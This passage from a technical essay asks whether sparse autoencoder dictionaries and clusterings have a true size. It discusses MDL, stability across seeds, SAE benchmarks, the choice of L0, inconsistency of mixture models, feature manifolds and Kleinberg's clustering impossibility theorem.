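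That number is no more trustworthy than BIC's, because the formula gives every latent a name of the same length. A better code would use short names for common latents and long ones for rare latents. Adding rare latents would then lengthen the code by less than one bit per active latent, and the widest dictionary might score best after all.

MDL can also discourage needless splitting. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of tokens. With two latents, the description length under Ayonrinde and colleagues' method is 0.938 bits per token. Adding a third latent for the combination, so that only one is ever active, lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. If each feature is still present on 10% of tokens but they occur together on 8%, the third latent reduces the description length to 0.685 bits. An L0 penalty favours the extra latent in both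 cases, but MDL favours it only when the combination is common enough.

The coloured shapes are a harder case. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, and naming one of the nine combinations takes log₂ 9. Both come to 3.17 bits, so the length of an ideal code doesn't decide between six latents and nine. The six-latent dictionary takes less space to write down, but the nine-latent one gives sparser descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues' method codes each latent separately, without using the fact that a red object can't be blue. It gives 5.5 bits for six latents and 4.5 for nine, and therefore selects the compounds. The result of an MDL criterion still depends on the chosen code and its assumptions about how features occur together.

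### Training again from another seed

The closest equivalent of a stability test for SAEs is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights, or seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) ran an early test with two seeds and found the results robust. Leask and colleagues had also found high agreement when they compared SAEs of equal width.

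Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

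Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

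Part of the conflict with the earlier results comes from the type of SAE. The earlier studies used narrower SAEs with ReLU activations and a penalty on activation size, and Paulo and Belrose also found such SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Overlap fell as they increased the width or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. Choosing the width by agreement between seeds would therefore tend to select the narrowest dictionary available, much as K = 1 is always stable for clusters.

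Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often a match for each latent reappeared in the other runs. Most latents returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table shows how the shares varied with the type of SAE and L0:

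| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Removing the latents that returned in nearly every run damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, though many still received plausible automatic explanations. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects something the network has learned.

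Counting the stable latents does not give a single number of features. Even with the width fixed at 16,384, the shares in the table correspond to between 8,200 and 13,300 stable latents, depending on the design and L0. A different similarity threshold would change these counts again.

An unstable latent can also reflect real structure. Although the unstable latents differed between runs, the subspaces they spanned were largely the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the seed.

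This resembles Ben-David and colleagues' explanation of instability as a tie between solutions. But their theorem doesn't cover SAEs directly, because it assumes the method finds the best solution. SAE training can get stuck in a worse one, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Low overlap can therefore come from ties, poor training, or both, and none of these shows that the width is wrong.

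### Benchmark results by width

Another approach is to compare dictionaries by how well they perform. *SAEBench* (2025) tests, among other things, reconstruction, how easy single latents are to explain, and how well a dictionary isolates a concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the accompanying suite as containing 252 SAEs for two language models, covering seven designs, three widths (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536) and six levels of sparsity.

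Wider dictionaries generally did better at reconstruction and had latents that were easier to explain. But in designs without a built-in hierarchy, greater width could make a concept harder to isolate. Feature splitting and absorption probably explain both results. A narrow latent is often easier to describe than a broad one, but someone who wants to remove or detect a broad concept then has to find all the latents that cover parts of it. The best of the three widths therefore depends on the test and the design.

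Real language models come with no list of true features to check a dictionary against, but *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs matched these features best despite poor reconstruction. SAEBench found a similar pattern for them on language models. Reconstruction error, which the elbow and BIC rely on, can therefore favour a dictionary with worse latents.

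The benchmark recommends training with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) follows this advice and assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features. Training with so few latents is a reasonable way to imitate a dictionary that is too narrow, but it assumes that a language model has a definite list of features, longer than any dictionary trained so far. Good results on the benchmark therefore can't be evidence that such a list exists.

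### A correct L0?

All these comparisons also depend on L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value that researchers can find. It begins with synthetic data made from 50 features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were present on average. SAEs trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features that tended to occur together. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

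Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would have meant choosing the wrong one. With L0 set to 5, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while one with the true directions had an error of 4.88. An SAE limited to too few active latents can reduce its error by putting several correlated features into each one.

To find the correct L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly activation vectors align with latents that should be irrelevant to them. If each latent stands for one feature, most latents should have almost no overlap with a given input. Latents that mix features overlap with many more inputs. They compute the overlap of every latent's direction with every vector in a batch, sort the values, and take the one at a rank well below those of the latents likely to be active. This value should be lowest at the correct L0, and on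 the synthetic data the minimum was at 11.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents, the lowest value came at an L0 of roughly 200 to 250. They checked this with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. Across more than 100 tasks, performance peaked in the same range, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. For example, Bussmann and colleagues used 40 when they compared Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on the same layer.

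This is one of the better-supported criteria because two independent measures agree. It also fits Peng and colleagues' view that much feature splitting comes from too low an L0. But the synthetic features were perpendicular, and 32,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 2,304 dimensions. In the real model, even perfect latents would overlap with irrelevant inputs, so the lowest value may mark the true number of active features less precisely than in the synthetic case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the correct L0 to depend on the training data, and they leave open how it changes with width.

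Their method therefore finds an L0 for a given m and doesn't choose m. But if it is right, Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries, with an L0 of 35 to 44, may all have been too sparse, and researchers would have to redo the BIC and MDL calculations on dictionaries with a better L0. Choosing L0 by agreement between seeds would not lead to the same value, because in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell with every increase in L0 from 32 to 80.

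## When the count of components keeps growing

Unlike criteria such as the silhouette, which only compare partitions, mixture models assume something about how the data arose. They give the strongest argument for a true number of clusters. If the assumption is exactly right, the number is a property of the data's source and can be found from a large enough sample. But if the assumption is slightly wrong, the estimated number can keep growing as the sample grows.

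### When K is a fact

A finite mixture model assumes that each object comes from one of K simple probability distributions, called mixture components. If component j supplies a share pⱼ of the objects, the density of the data as a whole is

f(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ f(x; θⱼ)

where θⱼ stands for the parameters of component j. For a Gaussian on a line, these are its mean and variance. A component is part of the distribution, while a cluster is the set of observed objects that came from one component. A rare component may not have a cluster yet.

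K is a property of the distribution only if no other list of components produces the same f. Statisticians call a family of components identifiable if this is always true. Uniform distributions are not identifiable. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2 could come from one uniform component, or from two equally common ones that cover 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, and no amount of data could distinguish these cases. Gaussians are identifiable, so a mixture of two different Gaussians is never also a mixture of one or of three.

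When the family is identifiable, the analyst can treat K as unknown and give each possible value a prior probability, which the data then update to a posterior probability. Nobile proved in a 1994 doctoral thesis that the posterior probability of the true K tends to 1 as the sample grows. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) notes that this holds for almost all parameter values under very general conditions, but that the estimate is meaningful only to the extent that the assumed components have the right form. A statistician could therefore have counted the two Gaussian clouds for which the SAE loss preferred 1,000 latents.

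### One cluster, with probability zero

Many researchers avoid choosing K by fitting a Dirichlet process mixture. This model has infinitely many components, and the researchers report how many of them have produced any of the data so far. Miller and Harrison (2013) write in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* that population geneticists have used software based on this idea to study organisms from avocados to geckos.

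In a companion paper, *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency* (2013), the same two statisticians examined perhaps the easiest case. All the data come from one Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's components are also Gaussians with variance 1, and only their means are unknown. The right answer is one cluster, but the posterior probability of one cluster tends to 0 as the sample grows.

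The reason lies in the prior probabilities of different partitions. In the version they analysed, a particular partition of n objects into groups of sizes a₁, a₂, …, aₜ has the prior probability

(a₁ − 1)! × (a₂ − 1)! × … × (aₜ − 1)! / n!

The prior probability that all n objects form a single cluster is (n − 1)!/n!, or 1/n. The probability that one particular object is alone and the rest form one cluster is 1/(n(n − 1)). Any of the n objects could be the lone one, so the total probability of such a split is 1/(n − 1). With 100 objects, these probabilities are 1/100 for one cluster and 1/99 for one cluster plus a lone object.

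The data do little to rule out extra small clusters, because splitting off one object worsens the fit only by a limited factor, however large the sample. One-object splits alone keep the posterior probability of a single cluster from settling above about 74%. Splits that set two objects apart have about half as much prior probability as those that set one apart, splits of three have about a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so as the sample grows, these splits together drive the posterior probability of a single cluster to zero.

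Miller and Harrison think the model produces extra clusters mainly because, for any given number of clusters, the prior favours very unequal sizes. They consider this a larger problem than the model's infinite number of components, although the number of clusters expected under the prior does grow with the logarithm of the sample size. When they simulated data from four Gaussians, the fitted partitions typically had four large clusters and a few tiny ones.

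Tiny clusters are easy to remove, and researchers have found several ways to correct the count. Guha and colleagues proved that merging small clusters with their procedure after fitting the model recovers the true number. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) showed in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* that several related models share the inconsistency and that the same procedure corrects some of them. They also describe a result by Ascolani and colleagues, in which treating one of the Dirichlet process's settings as unknown solves the problem under mild assumptions. Nobile's finite mixture with a prior on K does not have this inconsistency.

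Miller and Harrison see the failure as a misuse of a model that is very good at estimating densities, so the failure is weak evidence against a true number of clusters. But all the repairs assume that the components have exactly the right form.

### A slightly wrong component

Real groups are rarely exactly Gaussian. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that even the slightest misspecification of the components overturns Nobile's result. The posterior probability of every finite K then tends to 0, so the estimate does not even settle on a wrong number. Their theorem has two main conditions:

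1. The distribution behind the data is not a finite mixture from the assumed family, but such mixtures can come as close to it as one likes, and the prior gives the close ones some probability.
2. The family is identifiable, its components change gradually with their parameters, and a component whose parameters run off to an extreme either flattens out or collapses into a spike.

Gaussians with unknown means and covariances meet the second condition.

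The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. Second, mixtures with a limited number of components, say five, can't get arbitrarily close to it. If they could, some sequence of five-component mixtures would approach the true distribution. If their parameters stayed within bounds, the limit would be a mixture of at most five components, which the first condition rules out. If some parameters went to an extreme, the mixtures would flatten out or develop a spike, and the true distribution does neither. So every five-component mixture is at least some fixed distance from the true distribution. Once the posterior concentrates within that distance, five components have almost no probability. The same argument works for every other number of components.

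The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. It can be built from Gaussians with the same centre and different spreads, but this takes infinitely many. One Gaussian may fit a small sample well enough. A larger sample shows the peak and tails more clearly, so a second Gaussian becomes worthwhile and, with still more data, a third.

Cai and colleagues saw this in simulations with 50 to 10,000 data points. The estimated number of components settled on the right value when the data came from one or two Gaussians, but it kept rising when the data came from one or two Laplace distributions. They also drew 99% of the data from two Gaussians, with means of 5 and 10, and 1% from a Laplace distribution centred on 0. The theorem implies that the estimate will not stop at three here either, though one could defend that answer because the data have three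 sources.

An upper limit on K does not help. When Cai and colleagues allowed at most six components, the estimate went to six as the sample grew for data from two Laplace distributions, but still went to two for data from two Gaussians. With misspecified components, the estimate from a large sample is therefore the limit that the analyst set. Similarly, BIC selected the widest of the eight dictionaries available.

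Cai and colleagues found the same growth in real data. One dataset recorded the activity of 558 genes in 3,008 cells from the cortex and hippocampus of mice, where biologists had already identified the cell types. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to nested samples of increasing size. The estimated number of components matched the known number of types at 100 cells and exceeded it with more cells. The estimate was right at 100 cells only because the sample was too small to show that the types are not Gaussian. In a second dataset, of 203 samples of human lung tissue, only the smallest subsets gave the known number.

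### How much does this matter in practice?

The theorem describes only what happens as the sample grows without limit. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested how large the errors are at ordinary sample sizes. They simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four Gaussian clouds in a plane and fitted both kinds of mixture to each.

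With correctly specified components, the Dirichlet process mixture overestimated the number of clusters only moderately. A fitted model yields thousands of sampled partitions, which researchers usually condense into one. Two methods of doing this gave four clusters for all 50 datasets, but a third gave 161 clusters in one example.

Misspecification was harder to correct. One of the four clouds was tilted, and Chaumeny and colleagues also fitted a model with diagonal covariance matrices, which allows only untilted clouds. Their most consistent method then usually gave seven clusters. In one example, the model used four untilted clusters to cover the tilted cloud.

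They repeated the comparison on 3,005 of the mouse cells, using the ten most variable genes. Biologists had sorted these cells into seven types. The last column of the table shows how well the resulting partitions match the seven types, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

| Shape allowed for a component | Most probable number, finite mixture with a prior on K | Most probable number, Dirichlet process mixture | Match with the known types |
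|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted clouds allowed | 8 | 8 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Untilted clouds only | 16 | 18 | 0.33 to 0.35 |

The shape of the components thus affected the count much more than the choice between the two kinds of mixture did. Chaumeny and colleagues find the result fairly reassuring, because the 16 or so clusters were roughly subdivisions of the eight and a biologist could still interpret them. They suspect that misspecified models mostly split true clusters, but they tested only one mild kind of misspecification, in few dimensions. In the last column, the model with eight clusters matched the seven types hardly better than the one with 16, so an estimate close to the true number doesn't mean that the analyst has found the right groups.

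A more flexible component would fit real groups better, but rarely perfectly, so the theorem would still apply. Flexibility can also destroy the identifiability that makes K well defined for rigid components. Hennig points out that a Gaussian mixture can be rewritten as a mixture of truncated Gaussians. For example, a single Gaussian can be cut at its mean into two equally weighted halves. Once the family includes such pieces, we cannot tell from the data whether there is one component or two.

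Alamichel and colleagues mention another approach, by Miller and Dunson, which requires only that the data be close to a sample from the model. It can estimate the number of Gaussian components even when the real groups are somewhat skewed. But someone has to choose how close the data must be, and the estimate can depend on that choice.

### Five components, four peaks, three dense regions

Even if the model is exactly right and K is known, K may not be the number of clusters anyone wants. Hennig gives an example with five Gaussian components in a plane. Their means are at (0, 0), (0, 5), (40, 2.5) and (70, 2.5), and two components of different shapes share the last mean. The density has only four peaks, and two of these are separated by just a shallow dip, so there are three clearly separate dense regions.

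A researcher who wants to know how many processes produced the data should answer five, since Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, but one looking for well-separated groups would probably say three. Hennig finds it hard to argue that the points in one of the components belong together, because they are so spread out.

Counting peaks instead of components avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it has a similar weakness. Hennig cites a result by Donoho that for any distribution, there are others with arbitrarily many more peaks that cannot be distinguished from it with any amount of data. Data can therefore support the claim that a density has at least four peaks, but not that it has at most four.

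### Recovering a dictionary of known width

None of these theorems is about SAEs. An SAE doesn't define a probability distribution for activation vectors, so it has no posterior probability for m. But the count of components grows because components of the wrong shape leave an error that more components can always reduce. The same might happen in dictionaries, though that would have to be shown separately.

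Sparse coding has its own theorems for the well-specified case, in which each data vector is a sum of a few directions from a true dictionary, sometimes with added noise. They give conditions under which one can recover that dictionary. Peng and colleagues' theorem about atomic features is a recent example.

*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) describes an earlier result by Hillar and Sommer. If a dictionary can reconstruct a certain set of sparse vectors, it is unique apart from the order and scale of its directions. In general, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of directions. The 2013 paper shows that under extra conditions, the required number grows only like r(log r + log d) for r directions in d dimensions.

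One of these conditions is incoherence, which means that no two directions are nearly parallel. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) defines it as an inner product of at most μ/√n between any two directions in n dimensions. If μ is 5, for example, two directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.18. The paper gives an algorithm for such dictionaries that runs in a reasonable time and tolerates substantial noise.

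The amount of data required also depends on the number of active directions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) covers a simpler class of dictionaries, and its guarantee requires more than about r³/(r − k)² well-spread data points, where r is the number of directions and at most k are active at once. Ignoring a constant factor, a dictionary of 100 directions needs 400 points if up to 50 are active and 10,000 if up to 90 are.

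Other results concern the loss that researchers minimise in practice. According to *Sparse and spurious* (2014), under suitable conditions a sparse coding loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even when the data contain noise and outliers. So if the dictionary has the right size, imperfect data need not move its directions far. But *Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) gives a condition that is almost necessary for the true dictionary to be a local minimum, even with unlimited data. If the true dictionary clearly fails this condition, training would move away from it even if it started there.

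These recovery results take the number of directions as given, so they are weaker than Nobile's theorem, which also recovers K. Peng and colleagues' theorem is closer to Nobile's because it also singles out a width. The theorems also exclude by assumption much of the splitting that makes the width hard to choose. Splitting replaces a direction with several close neighbours that are nearly parallel, and the incoherence assumption excludes such directions from the true dictionary.

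### Covering a circle

Suppose a feature is a circle rather than a single direction, which might suit something cyclical like the days of the week. Its activation vectors are spread uniformly around a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin of a plane. The dictionary has m latents with evenly spaced directions, and only one may be active at a time.

If a point lies at an angle t from the nearest latent, the best activation is cos t, which leaves a squared error of sin² t. The angle is never more than π/m, and averaging over the circle gives

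MSE = 1/2 − m sin(2π/m) / (4π)

The error is 0.182 with four latents, 0.050 with eight and 0.013 with 16. Each further doubling cuts it to about a quarter, but no finite number of latents represents the single feature exactly, just as no finite mixture of Gaussians exactly matches a Laplace distribution.

The growth stops once two latents can be active together. Three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° are then enough, because every point on the circle lies on or between two of them and is the sum of those two, each scaled by a suitable activation. For example, the point at 60° is the sum of the directions at 0° and 120°.

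An SAE's encoder can't produce exactly these activations, because it computes each one from a single weighted sum of the input. If there are four latents pointing right, left, up and down, the encoder can compute their activations exactly, because each is the point's horizontal or vertical coordinate, or the negative of that coordinate, with values below zero set to zero.

A mixture model cannot avoid the growing count by combining components, because each object comes from exactly one. The precedent is therefore weaker here than the similarity between the circle and the Laplace distribution suggests. This feature has no right width because L0 is set to 1.

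### What trained SAEs do with curves

Allowing more active latents does not guarantee that an SAE will use the compact solution, because the sparsity penalty still favours many narrow latents. The activations of the four latents just described add up to 1.27 on average, while the sum is close to 1 with many latents and only one active at a time.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with this penalty on a circle, an example of a feature manifold (a feature whose possible values form a curve or a surface). The SAEs covered the circle piece by piece, and the total loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of latents. On the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents.

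This would matter for m because latents spent on a common curved feature are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues worked out how an ideal SAE would divide its latents. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls in proportion to 1/n^β when n latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller, the number grows only like

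m^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would find about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. In such a case, the width would be a very poor guide to the number of features, even though that number was definite.

Michaud and colleagues did not establish whether real SAEs behave like this, and their best evidence suggests that real SAEs may not. In the experiments above, every point was equally far from the origin. They consider varying distances more realistic. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it might if a feature can be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. A circle would therefore use about four, the same number as in the compact solution.

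They also looked for near-duplicate latents in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found few. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, every latent whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97 had a neighbour that was never active. This makes very fine coverage of curves unlikely but is weaker evidence against coarser coverage, since neighbouring latents on a circle have a cosine similarity above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them.

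In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that in layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B, the activation vectors for days of the week, years, colours and temperatures lie along curves or curved surfaces. These shapes seem to affect the model's predictions, which changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation vector gradually from the centre of one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday.

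They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, the same small group of latents is active across the whole shape, like the four latents on the circle. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the shape. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is enough to represent the shape.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a shape that lies in k dimensions if the reconstruction error is low, k of the latents span those dimensions, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), ignoring the sign. For a flat curve, this limit is 1/3. Even eight latents evenly spaced on a circle exceed it, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing activations, which a trained encoder may not match.

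On synthetic data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes at an L0 of about 4. They shattered the shapes at a lower L0 and diluted them at a higher one. This is further evidence that an unsuitable L0 can cause splitting at a fixed width.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256, and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a shape as well as possible took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that responded to a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. It is hard to say how many features that is, since the year could count as one feature, two (decade and digit), or one for each latent involved.

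One could try to count the shapes instead of the latents. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents that together cover one shape. In a small test with three known shapes, patterns of joint activity were a much better guide to which latents belonged together than similarity of direction, which worked poorly. Their method recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and found one they had not known about, for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. But sorting latents into groups is itself a clustering problem, so counting shapes would still require deciding how many groups there are.

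## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Mixture models define a true number of clusters by assuming something about the source of the data. Without such an assumption, a clustering rule can use only the distances between objects. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that no such rule can meet three plausible requirements at once. The theorem does not apply when the number of clusters, K, is fixed, and it does not prove that data have no true number of clusters, though some readers take it that way.

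### Three axioms

A clustering function f takes a set of objects with the distances between them and returns a partition. The distances must be positive and the same in both directions, but they need not obey the triangle inequality. Since f returns a whole partition, it also chooses the number of groups. Kleinberg proposed three axioms:

1. Scale-invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition. It should not matter whether someone measured in miles or kilometres.
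2. Richness: for every partition of the objects, there are some distances for which f returns it.
3. Consistency: if distances within the groups that f returned shrink or stay the same, and distances between those groups grow or stay the same, f returns the same partition again.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering function for two or more objects satisfies scale invariance, richness and consistency together. Two objects have only one distance between them, and any value of it is a multiple of any other, so a scale-invariant function always gives the same partition. But two objects can be partitioned in two ways, and richness requires that the function be able to produce both. With three or more objects, the contradiction arises only if consistency is also required.

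### The proof

Kleinberg derived the theorem from a stronger result. A scale-invariant and consistent function never returns both a partition and a refinement of it, even for different distances. Richness would require it to return both, since every other partition refines the one with a single group.

The first step uses only consistency. Suppose f divides the numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 into the groups {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20, 21, 24, 25}. The smallest distance within a group is 1 and the largest distance between groups is 25. If we replace the distances with any others that are at most 1 within these groups and at least 25 between them, no distance within a group grows and none between groups shrinks, so f must return the same two groups. The pair (1, 25) is then called a forcing pair for this partition. Every partition that a consistent function returns has a forcing pair, and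 the pair remains forcing if we lower its first number or raise its second.

The second step uses scale-invariance. Take four objects A, B, C and D, and suppose f returns a single group for some distances and the pairs AB and CD for others. Suppose also that (1, 2) is a forcing pair for both partitions. For the single group, only the 1 matters, because there are no distances between groups.

Let the distance be 0.4 within each pair and 1 between objects from different pairs. No distance exceeds 1, so f must return one group. Doubling every distance gives 0.8 within pairs and 2 between them, so f must now return the two pairs. But a scale-invariant function must give the same answer after doubling, so no such f exists.

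The general proof follows the same plan. Let (a₁, b₁) force the coarse partition and (a₀, b₀) the fine one, with b₁ larger than a₁. Let the distance between fine groups be a₁ if they lie in the same coarse group and b₁ otherwise, and let all distances within fine groups be smaller than a₀a₁/b₀. These distances force the coarse partition. Multiplying them all by b₀/a₁ makes the distances between fine groups at least b₀ and those within them less than a₀, which forces the fine partition.

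The contradiction arises even with ordinary distances between points on a line. With the same forcing pairs, the points 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 must form one group. Multiplying them by 2.5 gives 0, 0.25, 2.25 and 2.5, which must form two pairs. The theorem therefore also applies to rules that group ordinary vectors, including activation vectors.

Kleinberg also showed that scale-invariance and consistency rule out nothing else. For any list of partitions in which none refines another, suppose f returns the one with the smallest sum of distances within groups. Shrinking distances within the chosen partition's groups lowers its sum at least as much as any other partition's, and increasing distances between its groups can raise only the other partitions' sums, so f is consistent. The partitions on the list may even have different numbers of groups, as {A, B}, {C, D} and {A, C}, {B}, {D} do. The two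 axioms do forbid a choice between nested partitions, such as the choice between two groups and four for the eight numbers.

### Three ways to stop single linkage

Any two of the axioms are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which joins objects in order of distance, by varying the rule for when to stop:

| Stopping rule | Eight numbers | Eight numbers multiplied by 3 | Axiom given up |
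|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at K groups, with K = 4 | four groups | four groups | richness |
| Join objects up to r apart, with r = 2 | four groups | eight groups | scale-invariance |
| Join objects up to a fixed share of the largest distance apart, here 10% | four groups | four groups | consistency |

The function never returns two groups or eight when K is fixed at 4. With a fixed distance r, the answer depends on the units. If the numbers are multiplied by 3, no two are within 2 of each other. If they are divided by 2, neighbouring pairs come within 1.5 of each other and the function returns two groups. This is a defect only if the units are arbitrary. Someone who knows that two readings of the same quantity never differ by more than 2 has a good reason to use r = 2 and should expect a different answer if the readings are three times as far apart.

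The largest distance is 25, so the third rule sets its limit at 2.5. Moving the upper four numbers up by 10 increases only distances between groups, so consistency requires the same four pairs. But the largest distance is now 35, which raises the limit to 3.5, so the pairs that are 3 apart merge, leaving two groups.

Because the stronger result concerns nested partitions, it also covers many rules that are not fully rich, such as choosing K by the highest mean silhouette. This rule can't return a single group, for which the silhouette is undefined, but it is scale-invariant and can return both a partition and its refinement, so it must violate consistency. The eight numbers give an example. The silhouette favours two groups for the original numbers. Tightening the pairs and moving the halves slightly apart gives 0.9, 1, 4, 4.1, 22.9, 23, 26 and 26.1. Every distance within the two groups has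 shrunk or stayed the same, and every distance between them has grown. But the mean silhouette is now 0.90 for two groups and 0.97 for four, so the rule switches to four.

### Is consistency reasonable?

Switching to four groups seems sensible here, which counts against the consistency axiom rather than the silhouette. Consistency is meant to ensure that stronger evidence for a partition doesn't overturn it, but the same change in the data can be even stronger evidence for another partition. *Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) gives an example with six good clusters that a consistent change turns into three better ones. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which tightening one cluster creates two distinct clusters inside it.

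Kleinberg tried a weaker version of consistency, called refinement-consistency, which lets the partition change as long as either the old or the new partition refines the other. The three axioms still contradict each other, but they become compatible if richness no longer requires just one partition, the one in which every object is its own cluster.

Kłopotek (2024) explains in *Wide Gaps and Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms for k–Means* that single linkage meets these weaker axioms if its distance limit is a multiple of the smallest distance in the data. With a multiple of 2, the eight numbers form four pairs in any units. If we then move the number 1 to 0.1, the limit falls from 2 to 0.2, so only 0 and 0.1 stay together and the other six numbers each form their own group. This result is refinement-consistent because the seven groups refine the four pairs, but few analysts would want a change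 in one pair to break up all the others.

K-means fails the original consistency axiom even when K is fixed, as Kleinberg proved for a broad class of methods based on centres. Suppose ten objects are all 2 apart and an eleventh is 3 away from each of them. With K = 2, k-means leaves the eleventh on its own, with an error of 18. If we then divide the ten into two halves and shrink the distances within each half to 0.1, keeping the ten together gives an error of 10.0, whereas separating the halves and putting the eleventh object with one of them gives only 7.5. K-means therefore separates the halves, although the only change was to bring objects in the same original cluster closer together.

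Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, show that this can happen even when the original groups are very well separated. But Kłopotek found that k-means with the same K keeps its partition after any consistent change if every distance between groups is larger than √(2W), where W is the k-means error.

On the eight numbers, this condition holds for two groups and for four. For two groups, W is 34 and the limit is 8.2, well below the smallest distance between the groups, which is 15. For four groups, W is 2 and the limit is 2, below the smallest distance of 3. It fails for three groups, where the limit is 6 and the smallest distance is 3. The condition can rule out a bad K, but it doesn't choose between two and four. To choose automatically, Kłopotek adds the requirement that no group may split into widely separated groups, which eliminates the partition into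 two. The resulting method satisfies the axioms only on data with such gaps, and only if the consistency axiom excludes changes that create new concentrations inside a group.

### Changing what the axioms ask for

The simplest way to avoid the impossibility is to choose the number of groups, K, beforehand instead of having the algorithm find it, and to require only that every partition into exactly K groups be possible. Zadeh and Ben-David showed in 2009 that the axioms are then compatible, and single linkage satisfies them. The impossibility proof no longer works because splitting a group always increases the number of groups, so two different partitions into K groups never refine each other.

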